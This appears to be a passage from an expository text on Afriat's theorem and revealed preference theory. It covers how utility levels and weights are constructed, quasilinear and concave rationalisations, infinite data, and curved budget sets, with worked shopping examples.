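The running time of this method grows with the cube of the number of observations. If every stage has an all-positive row, as always happens when the bundles are all different and satisfy SARP, the modified matrix is unnecessary and the time grows only with the square.

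### A formula for every level and weight

Dziewulski and colleagues avoid treating zeros separately by first sorting the observations into tiers. They place one bundle strictly above another if a chain of revealed preferences leads from the first to the second and none leads back. The tier of observation i, written |i|, is the length of the longest descending sequence of bundles above x_i. Cara's (3, 3) has nothing above it, so |1| = 0. The other bundles have only (3, 3) above them, so |2| = |3| = 1.

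The levels and weights then come from two formulas, which the observer applies one tier at a time from the top:

- u_i is the smallest of 0 and all the numbers u_j + λ_j a_jk, where j is in a higher tier than i and k is in the same tier as i (k may be i itself).
- λ_i is the largest of 1 and all the numbers (u_j − u_i)/a_ij, where j is in a higher tier than i.

For Cara, u_1 = 0 and λ_1 = 1. The second tier contains observations 2 and 3, which share the smallest of 0, 0 − 3 and 0 − 6, so u_2 = u_3 = −6. The weights are λ_2 = 6/3 = 2 and λ_3 = 6/4 = 1.5. These numbers satisfy all six inequalities:

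| i | j | u_j | u_i + λ_i a_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −6 | 0 + 1 × (−3) = −3 |
| 1 | 3 | −6 | 0 + 1 × (−6) = −6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −6 + 2 × 3 = 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −6 | −6 + 2 × 1 = −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −6 + 1.5 × 4 = 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −6 | −6 + 1.5 × 4 = 0 |

The proof that the formulas always work has three cases.

- *Bundle j is in a lower tier than i.* The number u_i + λ_i a_ij is one of those in the minimum that defines u_j, so u_j can't be larger.
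- *The two bundles are in the same tier.* They have the same level, so the inequality holds unless a_ij is negative. If it were negative, x_i would be strictly revealed preferred to x_j. GARP would then rule out any chain back from x_j to x_i, so x_j would be in a lower tier.
- *Bundle j is in a higher tier than i.* Then a_ij must be positive, because otherwise x_i would be revealed preferred to x_j and x_j could not be in a higher tier. The formula for λ_i makes the weight large enough.

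The induction gave (4, 1) a higher level than (1, 3), while the formula gives them the same level. Both solutions are valid, because Cara could not have afforded the other bundle in either observation 2 or observation 3.

### Choosing the levels first

Polisson and Renou start with a ranking of the bundles that agrees with the revealed preferences, then find all the utility levels, and then the weights. Their example shows that the ranking alone does not determine the levels.

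| Observation | Prices | Bought | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose that the shopper ranks (4, 1) highest and (2, 1) lowest. Levels of 3, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, but no weight works for observation 2. At its prices, (4, 1) costs 2 more than (2, 2), so the step up from 1 to 3 requires a weight of at least 1. The bundle (2, 1) costs 2 less than (2, 2), so the step down from 1 to 0 requires a weight of at most ½.

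The levels must therefore rise by smaller amounts towards the top. Polisson and Renou calculate how quickly the steps have to shrink and make each one a fixed fraction of the one below it. Here the fraction is a half, which gives levels of ¾, ½ and 0. Any weight from ⅛ to ¼ now works for observation 2, and one full set of weights is ⅛, ¼ and ½. The observer may compress the levels because utility is ordinal. If the levels had to keep their original proportions, some rankings that agree with every purchase would have no solution.

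### A proof by linear programming

Fostel and colleagues also prove, without constructing a solution, that one exists. They write the Afriat inequalities as a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The expression to minimise is zero, so the only question is whether any numbers satisfy the inequalities. They require every weight to be at least 1, and the observer can rescale any solution to meet this requirement.

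Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*. This one has a variable x_ij for each Afriat inequality and a variable y_i for each requirement that λ_i ≥ 1. None of them may be negative. The dual maximises the sum of the y_i subject to two conditions for every observation i:

- the sum of x_ij over all j equals the sum of x_ji over all j;
- y_i plus the sum of a_ij x_ij over all j equals zero.

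We can think of x_ij as an amount flowing along an arrow from observation i to observation j. The first condition makes the flow into each observation equal the flow out of it. The second condition multiplies the entry on each arrow leaving observation i by its flow and requires the sum of these products to be at most zero, and negative if y_i is positive.

Setting every variable to zero satisfies both conditions and gives a total of zero. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the original inequalities have a solution if no other values of the variables give a higher total. It remains to show that a positive y_i would violate GARP.

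We first remove any flow around cycles whose entries are all zero by subtracting the same amount of flow from every arrow on the cycle. This leaves the y_i unchanged. If some y_i is positive, at least one arrow out of i carries flow and has a negative entry. We follow that arrow to observation j. Flow enters j, so it must also leave, and at least one arrow carrying it out must have a zero or negative entry, because otherwise the sum for j would be positive. Repeating this step eventually completes a cycle with no positive entries. At least one of its entries must be negative, because we removed the flow around all-zero cycles, so the cycle violates GARP.

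### Cycles that add up to less than zero

We can see what the weights do by drawing one of these arrows from every observation to every other. Let a_ij be the length of the arrow from i to j, which may be negative. GARP forbids only the cycles that Fostel and colleagues call "obviously negative". These have at least one arrow of negative length and none of positive length, so you can tell that the sum is negative without adding the lengths.

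Suppose the weights are given and only the levels are unknown. Adding the inequalities around a cycle cancels the levels and leaves the requirement that the weighted lengths λ_i a_ij sum to at least zero. This condition is also sufficient, because if no cycle has a negative sum, there is a shortest route from observation 1 to every other observation, and the lengths of these routes can serve as the levels. The inequality u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i a_ij then holds because the shortest route to j can't be longer than the shortest route to i followed by the direct step from i to j.

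Three observations have five cycles. For Cara, the sums are:

| Cycle | Equal weights of 1 | Weights (1, 2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2–1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1–3–1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2–3–2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1–2–3–1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1–3–2–1 | 1 | 6 |

With equal weights, the cycle 1–3–1 has the sum −6 + 4 = −2, so no utility levels can work. Raising the third weight to 1.5 turns the 4 into 6 and brings the sum to zero. By Afriat's theorem, if no cycle is obviously negative, the observer can multiply each row by a positive number so that no cycle has a negative sum.

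### Equal weights and quasilinear utility

Sometimes the observer has reason to keep the weights equal. A utility function is *quasilinear* if it adds the money left over to the utility of the goods, so that an extra pound is always worth the same. With every weight equal to 1, the Afriat inequality rearranges to

u_i − p_i·x_i ≥ u_j − p_i·x_j.

The shopper then chooses the bundle whose utility minus cost is largest. Brown and Calsamiglia (2004) proved in *The Strong Law of Demand* that a quasilinear utility function rationalises a finite list exactly when the Afriat inequalities have a solution with equal weights. The matching condition on the data is *cyclical monotonicity*, which requires the entries along every cycle in the revealed preference matrix to sum to at least zero. Cara satisfies GARP but fails this stricter test.

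In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) explain that cyclical monotonicity rules out a *money pump*, a series of trades that takes money from the shopper and leaves the trader's stock unchanged. Cara's choices violate cyclical monotonicity, so a trader could profit from her. In observation 1, the trader could sell her (3, 3) for 18 and buy (1, 3) for 12. In observation 3, the trader could sell her (1, 3) for 5 and buy (3, 3) for 9. The trader would end with the same stock and a profit of 2, which is the −2 from the cycle with its sign reversed. Cara could have kept the 2 herself by swapping the two purchases, which would have cost her 21 instead of 23.

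Whether she made a mistake depends on whether she could move money between the two occasions. The swap requires 9 in observation 3, when she spent only 5. If 5 was all she had, she could not have made the swap, and her purchases may have been the best available each time. If she had one sum of money for all three occasions, the loss of 2 looks more like a mistake. Lanier and colleagues cite Martin Browning's result that cyclical monotonicity also characterises a shopper who maximises the sum of her utilities from all the occasions within one overall budget.

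Dziewulski and colleagues describe a result by Polisson and Quah that gives unequal weights another meaning. Suppose Cara spends the rest of her money on petrol, and each litre adds 1 to her utility. The weight is the utility she gets from an extra pound, which is 1 divided by the price of petrol. With petrol prices of 1, ½ and ⅔, her purchases maximise a quasilinear utility function with the weights (1, 2, 1.5). Any list that satisfies GARP can be explained this way if the observer does not know the price of the other good. Cyclical monotonicity is a stricter test because it keeps that price fixed.

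The assumption of equal weights is most plausible when the sums are small compared with what people own, because a few dollars hardly change the value of the next one. Castillo and Freer (2021), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, tested it in a laboratory with 65 undergraduates, who chose contracts for entering data. Each student saw 20 menus, each with ten combinations of work and pay, and received an average of 15 dollars. After students whose choices could easily have been random were excluded, 77% of the rest made choices consistent with a locally non-satiated utility function, and 86% of those made choices also consistent with a quasilinear one. The 86% may overstate the support for equal weights, because 11 of the 65 students chose the same number of tasks every time, which passes the test whatever the wages. Equal weights seem much less plausible over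 a year of household spending, during which someone may lose a job or get a rise.

If they do hold, differences between quasilinear utility levels measure how strongly a consumer prefers one bundle to another, and the area under the demand curve gives the exact change in the consumer's welfare when prices change. Brown and Calsamiglia's *Alfred Marshall's cardinal theory of value* (2014) connects constant marginal utility of money with Marshall's economics.

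Equal weights are not the only restriction an observer might impose. Kolesnikov, Kudryavtseva and Nagapetyan (2013), in *Remarks on the Afriat's Theorem and the Monge–Kantorovich Problem*, study homogeneous utility functions, for which doubling every quantity doubles utility. For such a shopper, 1% more money buys 1% more of everything and gives 1% more utility, so the weight is the utility level divided by the amount spent. The Afriat inequality becomes

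u_j ≤ u_i × (p_i·x_j)/(p_i·x_i).

Multiplying these inequalities around a cycle cancels the levels, so the product of the cost ratios must be at least 1. For Cara's cycle 1–3–1, the product is 12/18 × 9/5 = 1.2, and the other four cycles also meet the condition. A homogeneous utility function can therefore rationalise her purchases even though a quasilinear one can't.

### Only the signs matter for the test

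The inductive proof uses just the matrix's zero diagonal and GARP, which depends only on the signs of the entries. It therefore still works if other numbers with the same signs replace them. If Cara's −6 were −600, levels of (0, −3, −600) and weights of (1, 1, 150) would solve the inequalities.

He and Hu (2026) state this independence from size as a theorem in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* and prove it geometrically. They represent each cycle as a list of n numbers, one for each observation. Each number is the entry the cycle uses at that observation, or zero if the cycle skips it. GARP forbids any list with a negative number and no positive ones. They show that no weighted average of the permitted lists has this form either, whatever the sizes of the entries. A plane (or its equivalent in n dimensions) therefore separates the averages from the forbidden lists, and its coefficients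 serve as the weights.

Since the sizes are free, the observer can choose them so that equal weights always work. With n observations, He and Hu replace every positive entry with n/(n + 1) and every negative entry with −1/(n + 1), and leave the zeros alone. Calling the new entries ã_ij, they prove that GARP holds exactly when there are numbers φ_1, …, φ_n, called *potentials*, such that

φ_j − φ_i ≤ ã_ij for all i and j.

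Under GARP, no cycle of the new entries has a negative sum, because every cycle either consists entirely of zeros or contains a positive entry that outweighs any negative ones. A cycle visits each observation at most once, so a positive entry shares its cycle with at most n − 1 negative ones. The sum of such a cycle is at least n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

For Cara, n is 3, so the positive entries become ¾ and the negative ones −¼. The cycle 1–3–1 now sums to ½ instead of −2, and the potentials (0, −¼, −¼) satisfy all six inequalities. Both negative entries in Ben's matrix become −⅓, so his inequalities require each of his two potentials to be at least ⅓ lower than the other, which is impossible.

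The potentials are closely related to the ranking that Quah used to restate GARP. A negative entry requires bundle j to have a lower potential than bundle i, and a zero entry requires j's potential to be no higher than i's. Conversely, any suitable ranking gives potentials that satisfy all the inequalities if its ranks are spaced 1/(n + 1) apart. He and Hu's version has n unknowns instead of 2n, and they use it to speed up the search for the largest set of observations that satisfies GARP, which is the basis of the Houtman–Maks index.

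Potentials are enough for the test but not for building a utility function, because they don't reflect how much each bundle cost. With Cara's actual receipts and equal weights of 1, the potentials (0, −¼, −¼) would violate the requirement that u_3 ≤ u_1 − 6. The function must be consistent with the actual budgets, so its utility levels and weights must solve the original Afriat inequalities.

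## Building the utility function and which of its properties come free

Once the Afriat inequalities have a solution, one formula turns the utility levels and weights into a utility function for every bundle, including those the shopper never bought:

U(x) = the minimum over all observations i of u_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i).

Each observation i contributes one term, which is the utility level of the bundle bought plus λ_i times the extra cost of x over that bundle at the observation's prices. Like the tangents behind the Afriat inequalities, each term is an upper bound on the utility that a concave function with these levels and weights could give to x. The formula sets the utility of x equal to the smallest of these bounds.

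With levels of (0, −6, −6) and weights of (1, 2, 1.5), Cara's utility function is

U(apples, loaves) = min{3(apples + loaves) − 18, −6 + 2(apples + 2 loaves − 6), −6 + 1.5(2 apples + loaves − 5)}.

The table gives the three terms for her purchases and for (2, 2), which she never bought.

| Bundle | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | −3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
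| (1, 3) | −6 | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| (2, 2) | −6 | −6 | −4.5 | −6 |

### Why the formula works

The proof that U rationalises the data has two steps.

1. *Every purchased bundle keeps its level.* At x_i, the term for observation i is u_i, because the extra cost is zero. The term for any other observation j is u_j + λ_j a_ji, which the Afriat inequalities require to be at least u_i. The minimum is therefore u_i.
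2. *No affordable bundle has a higher utility.* Suppose y costs no more than x_i at prices p_i. Its extra cost is zero or negative and the weight is positive, so the term for observation i is at most u_i. U(y) can't exceed any of its terms, so it is at most u_i, which is U(x_i).

The function also has three convenient properties.

- *It is continuous.* No term jumps, and the minimum of finitely many functions without jumps has no jumps either.
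- *It is strictly increasing*, meaning that more of any single good raises utility. Prices and weights are positive, so an extra slice of bread raises every term and therefore the minimum.
- *It is concave.* At a mixture of two bundles, each term equals the same mixture of its values at the two bundles. Those values are at least as high as U there, so every term is at least the mixture of the two utilities, and so is the minimum.

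*Afriat's theorem* needs the formula only for quantities of zero or more, but *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out that all three properties also hold for negative quantities.

Cara's indifference curves are made of straight segments joined at kinks. The curve for utility −6 runs from (0, 5) to (1, 3), then to (2, 2) and on to (6, 0). Along these three segments she would give up 2 loaves, 1 loaf and half a loaf, respectively, for another apple. These are the relative prices in observations 3, 1 and 2. The curve through (3, 3) runs straight from (0, 9) to its only kink at (3, 3), then straight to (9, 0).

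The shape leads to some odd predictions. If Cara had just enough money for (3, 3), she would buy that bundle whenever an apple cost more than half as much as a loaf but less than twice as much. At prices (1, 2) with 6 to spend, every bundle on the line from (2, 2) to (6, 0), including her actual purchase of (4, 1), would tie for best.

### Properties that finite data cannot refute

The formula works for every finite list that satisfies GARP, which includes every finite list that fits a locally non-satiated preference. So no such list can refute continuity, concavity or monotonicity.

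The shopper's real preferences may still lack these properties. Suppose someone who dislikes bread buys 4 apples when apples and loaves each cost 1. The formula gives the utility function apples + loaves − 4, under which a loaf is as good as an apple. This function fits the data because the shopper could only have bought bread by giving up apples.

A person's true utility function may not be concave either. Fay dislikes mixing foods, and her utility is the larger of her two quantities. She ranks (6, 0) and (0, 6) equally but gets only half as much utility from their midpoint, (3, 3), so her utility function is not concave. At any prices, she spends all her money on the cheaper good. Someone with the concave utility function apples plus loaves could make exactly the same purchases, so we could never tell the two functions apart by collecting more of Fay's receipts.

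Paul Samuelson noticed in 1950 that a shopper's choices at fixed prices never reveal the shape of an indifference curve where it bulges away from the origin, because the shopper always does at least as well at a bundle outside the bulge. Polisson and Renou take their title from his remark that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness". Diewert drew the same conclusion from Afriat's construction in 1973.

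Choices can also fail to show that a preference is discontinuous. Suppose Gus always prefers more apples and considers bread only to break ties. No utility function represents his preference, but he spends everything on apples at any prices, as would someone whose utility is the number of apples. Reny mentions this as a well-known case where a utility function explains the behaviour but does not represent the preference that produced it.

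### Why concavity costs nothing

Polisson and Renou trace the result to the fact that utility is ordinal and the data are finite. In their example with the bundles (4, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1), utility levels of 3, 1 and 0 failed, but the compressed levels ¾, ½ and 0 worked. The first levels failed because of the bundle (3, 1), which is halfway between the best and the worst. Concavity would require its utility to be at least 1.5. But the shopper bought (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), when (3, 1) cost the same 8, so the utility of (3, 1) can be at most 1.

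With the compressed levels, concavity requires (3, 1) to have a utility of at least ⅜, which is less than the utility of ½ for the bundle the shopper bought.

Finiteness matters because this adjustment has to work for every group of three bundles at once. Each group limits how large the upper step in utility can be relative to the lower one. With finitely many groups, the tightest limit is above zero, so the observer can shrink the steps enough to meet all the limits, but with infinitely many groups the limits could approach zero.

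The observer loses this freedom if the utility numbers mean more than a ranking. In expected utility theory, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying all the prize utilities by the same positive number leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, but compressing only the highest ones can change it. Finite data can therefore refute concavity in the prizes, which is equivalent to risk aversion.

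GARP does not guarantee a symmetric utility function either, as an example from Dziewulski and colleagues shows. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads costs 2, while the same ticket for tails costs 1. A gambler buys one heads ticket when the same money would have bought two tails tickets. A single purchase always satisfies GARP, so some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. But no such function treats heads and tails alike, because two tails tickets offer the same chance of a larger prize.

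### A single best bundle

Afriat's theorem allows two different chosen bundles to have the same utility, and sometimes the data require it. For example, a shopper might buy (1, 3) and then (3, 1) with the same budget when both goods have the same price. SARP rules out such cases.

Dziewulski and colleagues credit Matzkin and Richter (1991) and Lee and Wong (2005) with proving that SARP is necessary and sufficient for a continuous, strictly increasing and *strictly concave* utility function. Strictly concave means that the utility of a mixture of two different bundles is higher than the same mixture of their utilities. Such a function can't have two best bundles in one budget set, because a mixture of them would be affordable and better than both.

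The construction modifies Afriat's in two ways. It first makes the inequalities strict for any two different bundles:

u_j < u_i + λ_i a_ij.

To solve them, the observer subtracts 1 from each upper bound in the formula for the levels and adds 1 to each utility difference in the formula for the weights. For Cara, this gives levels of (0, −7, −7) and weights of (1, 8/3, 2). Every inequality now has a margin of at least 1.

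The second change bends each term downwards. The observer subtracts from the term for observation i ε times a strictly convex function that is zero at x_i and positive everywhere else, such as √(1 + d²) − 1, where d is the distance from x to x_i. If ε is small enough, the change stays within the margins, so every purchased bundle keeps its utility level. Each term also still rises with every good. Any other bundle the shopper could have afforded at observation i now has utility strictly below u_i, so x_i is the only best choice.

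Lee and Wong use a more complicated construction to prove that demand can also be infinitely differentiable, so that purchases change smoothly with prices and income.

### Smooth indifference curves

A list can satisfy SARP and still require a utility function with a kink. Suppose a shopper buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 1) and again at prices (1, 2). The list satisfies SARP because it contains only one bundle. If utility were smooth with positive marginal utilities, the first-order conditions would require the marginal utility of an apple to equal that of a loaf at the first prices and to be half as large at the second. Both can't be true at the same bundle, so the indifference curve through (3, 3) must have a kink.

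Chiappori and Rochet (1987) showed that this is the only additional obstacle when every purchase contains some of each good, and Matzkin and Richter extended the result to all bundles. For such purchases, a strictly increasing, strictly concave and infinitely differentiable function fits the list if and only if the list satisfies SARP and the shopper never buys the same bundle at different relative prices. Cara's list meets both conditions, so the kinks in her indifference curves come from Afriat's formula and not from her choices.

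The second condition is not necessary if there is a good the shopper doesn't buy. Someone who buys only apples may find bread too expensive at both sets of prices, which is compatible with smooth indifference curves.

A repeated purchase is weak evidence of a kink, because people often buy the same basket out of habit and shops sell many goods only in fixed sizes.

### Infinite data

A whole demand function amounts to infinitely many observations. Afriat's formula sets the utility of a bundle to the lowest of the upper bounds given by the observations, so it may fail here because infinitely many bounds can have no lowest one, or can fall without limit.

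Reny avoids this with a construction that has no weights. It starts from a bundle x and moves to a bundle the shopper chose when x was affordable, then to one the shopper chose when that second bundle was affordable, and so on. The total starts at zero, and each step subtracts the money the shopper would have had left over after buying the earlier bundle instead. The utility of x is the lowest total any such chain reaches. If x was never affordable, its utility is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its quantities.

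For Cara, this gives (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 3) utilities of 0, −3 and −6. The function fits her choices, but it jumps at (5, ½). That bundle has a utility of −3 because it was just affordable in observation 2, when she bought (4, 1), and (4, 1) would have left her with 3 in observation 1. With slightly more apples, the bundle would not have been affordable in observation 2, and its utility would rise to about −1.5.

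The totals can't fall below the negative of the shopper's total spending. Rescaling the prices in any observation doesn't change whether the data satisfy GARP, so Reny can keep the total spending in every finite part of the list at or below 1. The utilities then stay between −1 and 1, so he can pass to the limit.

For any infinite list that satisfies GARP, the limit gives a monotone and *quasiconcave* utility function. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. This is weaker than concavity, but it still rules out indifference curves that bow away from the origin.

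Reny's examples show that losing continuity or concavity is sometimes unavoidable. A utility function is *upper semicontinuous* if it never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of bundles. In Dziewulski and colleagues' simplified version of his counterexample, a shopper buys one apple, (1, 0), at prices (1, 1). At prices (1, 2), the shopper buys bundles (3/t, 1 − 2/t) for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with a slightly larger budget each time.

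| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| t = 2: (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| t = 4: (0.75, 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| t = 100: (0.03, 0.98) | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| Limit: (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

At prices (1, 2), each bundle in the sequence costs more than the ones before it, so utility must rise along the sequence and stay above that of (1, 0). None of these bundles was affordable when the shopper bought (1, 0), so GARP holds. But their limit, (0, 1), was affordable then, so its utility can't exceed that of (1, 0), and utility therefore drops at the limit.

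One function that fits is apples + loaves when that sum is at most 1, and apples + 2 loaves otherwise. Under this function, some budgets have no best bundle. For example, at prices (3, 4) with 4 to spend, the shopper gains by swapping apples for bread as long as some apple remains, but loses by giving up the last of it. If the list stopped after 100 purchases, a continuous function could fit by rising steeply just beyond the first budget line.

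Reny also shows that upper semicontinuity is restored if, for every purchase, there are others at the same prices with slightly larger budgets and bundles arbitrarily close to it. In the counterexample, the purchase at prices (1, 1) has no such neighbours.

His example for concavity uses the function loaves + √(apples + loaves²), whose indifference curves are straight lines with different slopes. The line for a utility of 1 runs from (1, 0) to (0, 0.5), and the line for 1.1 runs from (1.21, 0) to (0, 0.55). At prices (1, 2), moving from the first line to the second costs 0.21 at the apple end but only 0.10 at the bread end. With a concave function, the marginal utility of money must be the same at both ends of a straight indifference line. Relabelling the utility levels can't remove this difference, because it changes the gain by the same amount at both ends. If the data include every purchase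 this function allows, no concave function fits.

These examples have little bearing on household surveys, and Reny notes that real data are always finite. The examples matter to someone who starts from a complete demand function, because continuity and concavity then have testable consequences of their own.

### What two papers from October 2026 add

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) explains that Reny's utility function rises when the quantities of all goods rise. Dziewulski and colleagues left open whether there is always a quasiconcave function that also rises with each good separately. Gus's purchases at every combination of prices and income are a counterexample.

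Suppose such a function U existed. For any quantity of apples a, U(a, 1) would be greater than U(a, 0). For any larger quantity b, Gus chose (b, 0) at some prices where bread was cheap enough that he could have afforded (a, 1), so U(b, 0) is at least U(a, 1). Each quantity of apples therefore has its own interval, from U(a, 0) to U(a, 1), and these intervals can't overlap. Each interval contains a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more possible quantities of apples than fractions, so U can't exist.

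For preferences, by contrast, Quah and Tang (2026) prove in *Revealed Convex Preference* that GARP is necessary and sufficient for a strictly increasing convex preference to explain the choices, even with infinitely many budgets. A preference is convex if mixing a bundle with one at least as good never makes it worse. Gus's preference is an example, and it shows why the theorem can't guarantee a utility function.

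If the shopper chose only finitely many different bundles, another of their results provides a strictly increasing, quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous utility function, even if the list of prices is infinite. Continuity may still fail. In one of Reny's examples, a shopper's choices at infinitely many prices imply that an apple is better than any part of a loaf but worse than a whole one, so utility must jump at one loaf. Quah and Tang's theorem on GARP also covers some curved budgets, but convexity is an additional restriction for curved budgets in general.

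De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, weaken the condition on the data instead. Rockafellar's original theorem concerns cyclical monotonicity, the condition for quasilinear utility. De Pascale and Pegon require only that no cycle in the revealed preference matrix consists entirely of negative entries. They prove that this holds exactly when some upper semicontinuous, quasiconcave utility function gives every strictly cheaper bundle a lower utility than the chosen one. Their result allows infinitely many observations and zero or negative prices.

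This condition is weaker than GARP because it allows a cycle that mixes strict revealed preferences with ties. Suppose a shopper buys an apple, (1, 0), at prices (1, 1) and a loaf, (0, 1), at prices (1, 2). The second purchase reveals a strict preference for the loaf, because the apple was cheaper. But in the first, the shopper bought the apple when the loaf cost the same. These choices violate GARP but satisfy the weaker condition. A function of De Pascale and Pegon's kind can therefore fit the choices even if the shopper did not choose the best affordable bundle.

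Their theorem is thus compatible with Reny's counterexample. The function that fits his data becomes upper semicontinuous if bundles with apples + loaves exactly equal to 1 also get the value apples + 2 loaves. Every bundle cheaper than the one the shopper bought still has lower utility. But the loaf now has utility 2 and the apple utility 1, although they cost the same when the shopper chose the apple.

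## Curved budgets and reconstructing a cost function when the utility is known

Afriat's proof uses prices only to calculate how much more one bundle costs than another, and the extra cost need not be proportional to the quantities. *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006; journal version 2009) uses this to extend the theorem to budgets with bent or curved edges.

Curved budgets are common. A worker whose tax rate rises with income takes home less from each extra hour as their earnings grow. Someone who pays a higher interest rate on debt than they earn on savings faces a higher price for spending early when they are in debt. Discounts on large orders bend a budget the other way, because the unit price falls as the order grows. In some markets a trader's own order moves the price, and Forges and Minelli use their theorem to derive testable conditions for equilibrium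 in such markets.

### Price functions in place of prices

Let the *price function* c_i(x) give what bundle x would have cost in observation i. It must be continuous, and more of any good must cost more. The entries of the revealed preference matrix become

a_ij = c_i(x_j) − c_i(x_i).

GARP and the Afriat inequalities keep their form, and the utility function is

U(x) = the minimum over all observations i of u_i + λ_i (c_i(x) − c_i(x_i)).

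The original proofs carry over almost unchanged. The proof that a locally non-satiated shopper satisfies GARP relied on costs changing continuously, which they still do. The inequalities can be solved with any entries that have the right signs. Forges and Minelli's contribution was to use the values of the price function itself, which gives a utility function defined for every bundle, not just the purchased ones.

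Sometimes the observer knows which bundles were available but has no single price for them, for instance because the shopper had limited money and time. Forges and Minelli score a bundle by the smallest factor by which the budget set can be scaled and still include it. A bundle that takes 1.5 times the shopper's money and 1.2 times their time scores 1.5. For an ordinary budget, the score is the cost of the bundle divided by the amount spent. This works if the budget set is bounded, includes its edge, contains a bundle with some of every good, and lets the shopper take less of anything. The chosen bundle must also lie on the edge, so that no available bundle has more of every good.

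### Concavity is no longer free

With ordinary prices, every term in Afriat's formula is linear in the quantities, so the minimum of the terms is concave. When price functions replace those prices, the terms take the shape of the functions.

Fay, whose utility is the larger of her two quantities, shows the difference. No list of purchases at ordinary prices could reveal that she dislikes mixing foods. Suppose a shop charges 1 each for the first three apples and 3 for each further apple, and the same for loaves. Fay has 6 to spend on each of two days. She spends it all, buying (4, 0) on the first day and (0, 4) on the second.

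Both off-diagonal entries are zero, so GARP holds. With levels of 0 and weights of 1, the formula gives U(x) = c(x) − 6, where c is the shop's price function, and this fits both purchases. But no concave, locally non-satiated utility function fits them. Fay could have bought either bundle on either day, so the two must have the same utility, and concavity would make their midpoint, (2, 2), at least as good. The midpoint costs only 4 of her 6, so by local non-satiation she could have afforded something better than either purchase. The same argument excludes quasiconcave functions.

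If apples and loaves always cost 1 each and Fay had 4 to spend, she could buy the same two bundles. Their midpoint would then cost all of her 4, and a utility equal to apples plus loaves would explain her choices. Her choices reveal more about her taste under the surcharge because the midpoint then costs less than 4.

With discounts, by contrast, each further apple or loaf costs less than the one before, so the price function is concave. A minimum of concave functions is concave, so GARP again guarantees a concave utility function, as Dziewulski and colleagues note.

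For surcharges, Forges and Minelli give a separate test, which applies when any mixture of two affordable bundles is affordable and the price function is smooth at the chosen bundle. The observer replaces each budget with the ordinary budget line tangent to its edge at the chosen bundle. A concave, continuous and locally non-satiated utility function fits the original choices exactly when the choices satisfy GARP on these new budgets. At Fay's first purchase, another apple would cost 3 and another loaf 1, so the tangent has prices (3, 1). At those prices (4, 0) costs 12 and (0, 4) costs 4. On the second day the figures are reversed, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other and GARP fails.

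The tangent is the right replacement for the curved budget because utility is concave. If some bundle below the tangent were better than the chosen one, a short step towards it would also be an improvement. A short enough step stays within the budget, so the chosen bundle would not have been the best available.

At a corner, the edge of a budget has no single tangent, and lines with many different slopes touch it there. The budget in Fay's shop has a corner at (3, 3). Suppose another shopper buys (3, 3) there and then buys (5, 1) elsewhere at ordinary prices (2, 1). The second purchase costs 11, when (3, 3) would have cost 9.

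| Prices of the touching line | Cost of (3, 3) | Cost of (5, 1) | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 9 | 7 | Fails |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | Fails |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 11 | Holds |

One suitable line is enough. Here the concave utility function 2 × apples + loaves fits both purchases.

In *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) show how to search for such lines. The obvious inequalities are hard to solve because they multiply each unknown weight by the unknown prices of the line. Treating each product as a single unknown makes the inequalities linear, provided that the budget sets have flat faces or are unions of sets that do. Such sets can approximate any budget as closely as needed. Cherchye and colleagues also prove that a finite list that fits a continuous, locally non-satiated and quasiconcave utility function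 always fits a concave one. Choices from curved budgets can therefore refute concavity only by refuting quasiconcavity as well.

### Utilities that rise in a chosen order

Afriat's utility function rises with the quantity of each good, but sometimes the observer wants it to respect a different order. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) let the observer specify which options are objectively better than others, then ask whether a utility function that rises in this order could explain the choices. The options can be lotteries or streams of income as well as bundles of goods.

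The simplest case is the gambler who bought one heads ticket, (1, 0), but could have bought two tails tickets, (0, 2), for the same money. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every amount of money, its chance of paying more than that amount is at least as high as the other's, and for some amount it is higher. Both lotteries here pay something with probability ½, but only (0, 2) can pay more than 1, so it dominates (1, 0).

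Ordinary GARP does not detect this, so Nishimura and colleagues broaden the definition of revealed preference. A choice is revealed preferred to y if some available option was at least as high as y in the order, even if y was unavailable. The preference is strict if some available option was strictly higher. The gambler turned down (0, 2), which is strictly higher than (1, 0), so (1, 0) is strictly revealed preferred to itself, which is a forbidden cycle with one member.

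Another possible order is impatience, which ranks receiving the larger of two sums first above receiving it second. Someone who takes 1 pound now and 3 next year, when 3 now and 1 next year was available, violates the corresponding condition with a single choice. If the order is "more of each good" and the budgets are ordinary, the condition reduces to GARP.

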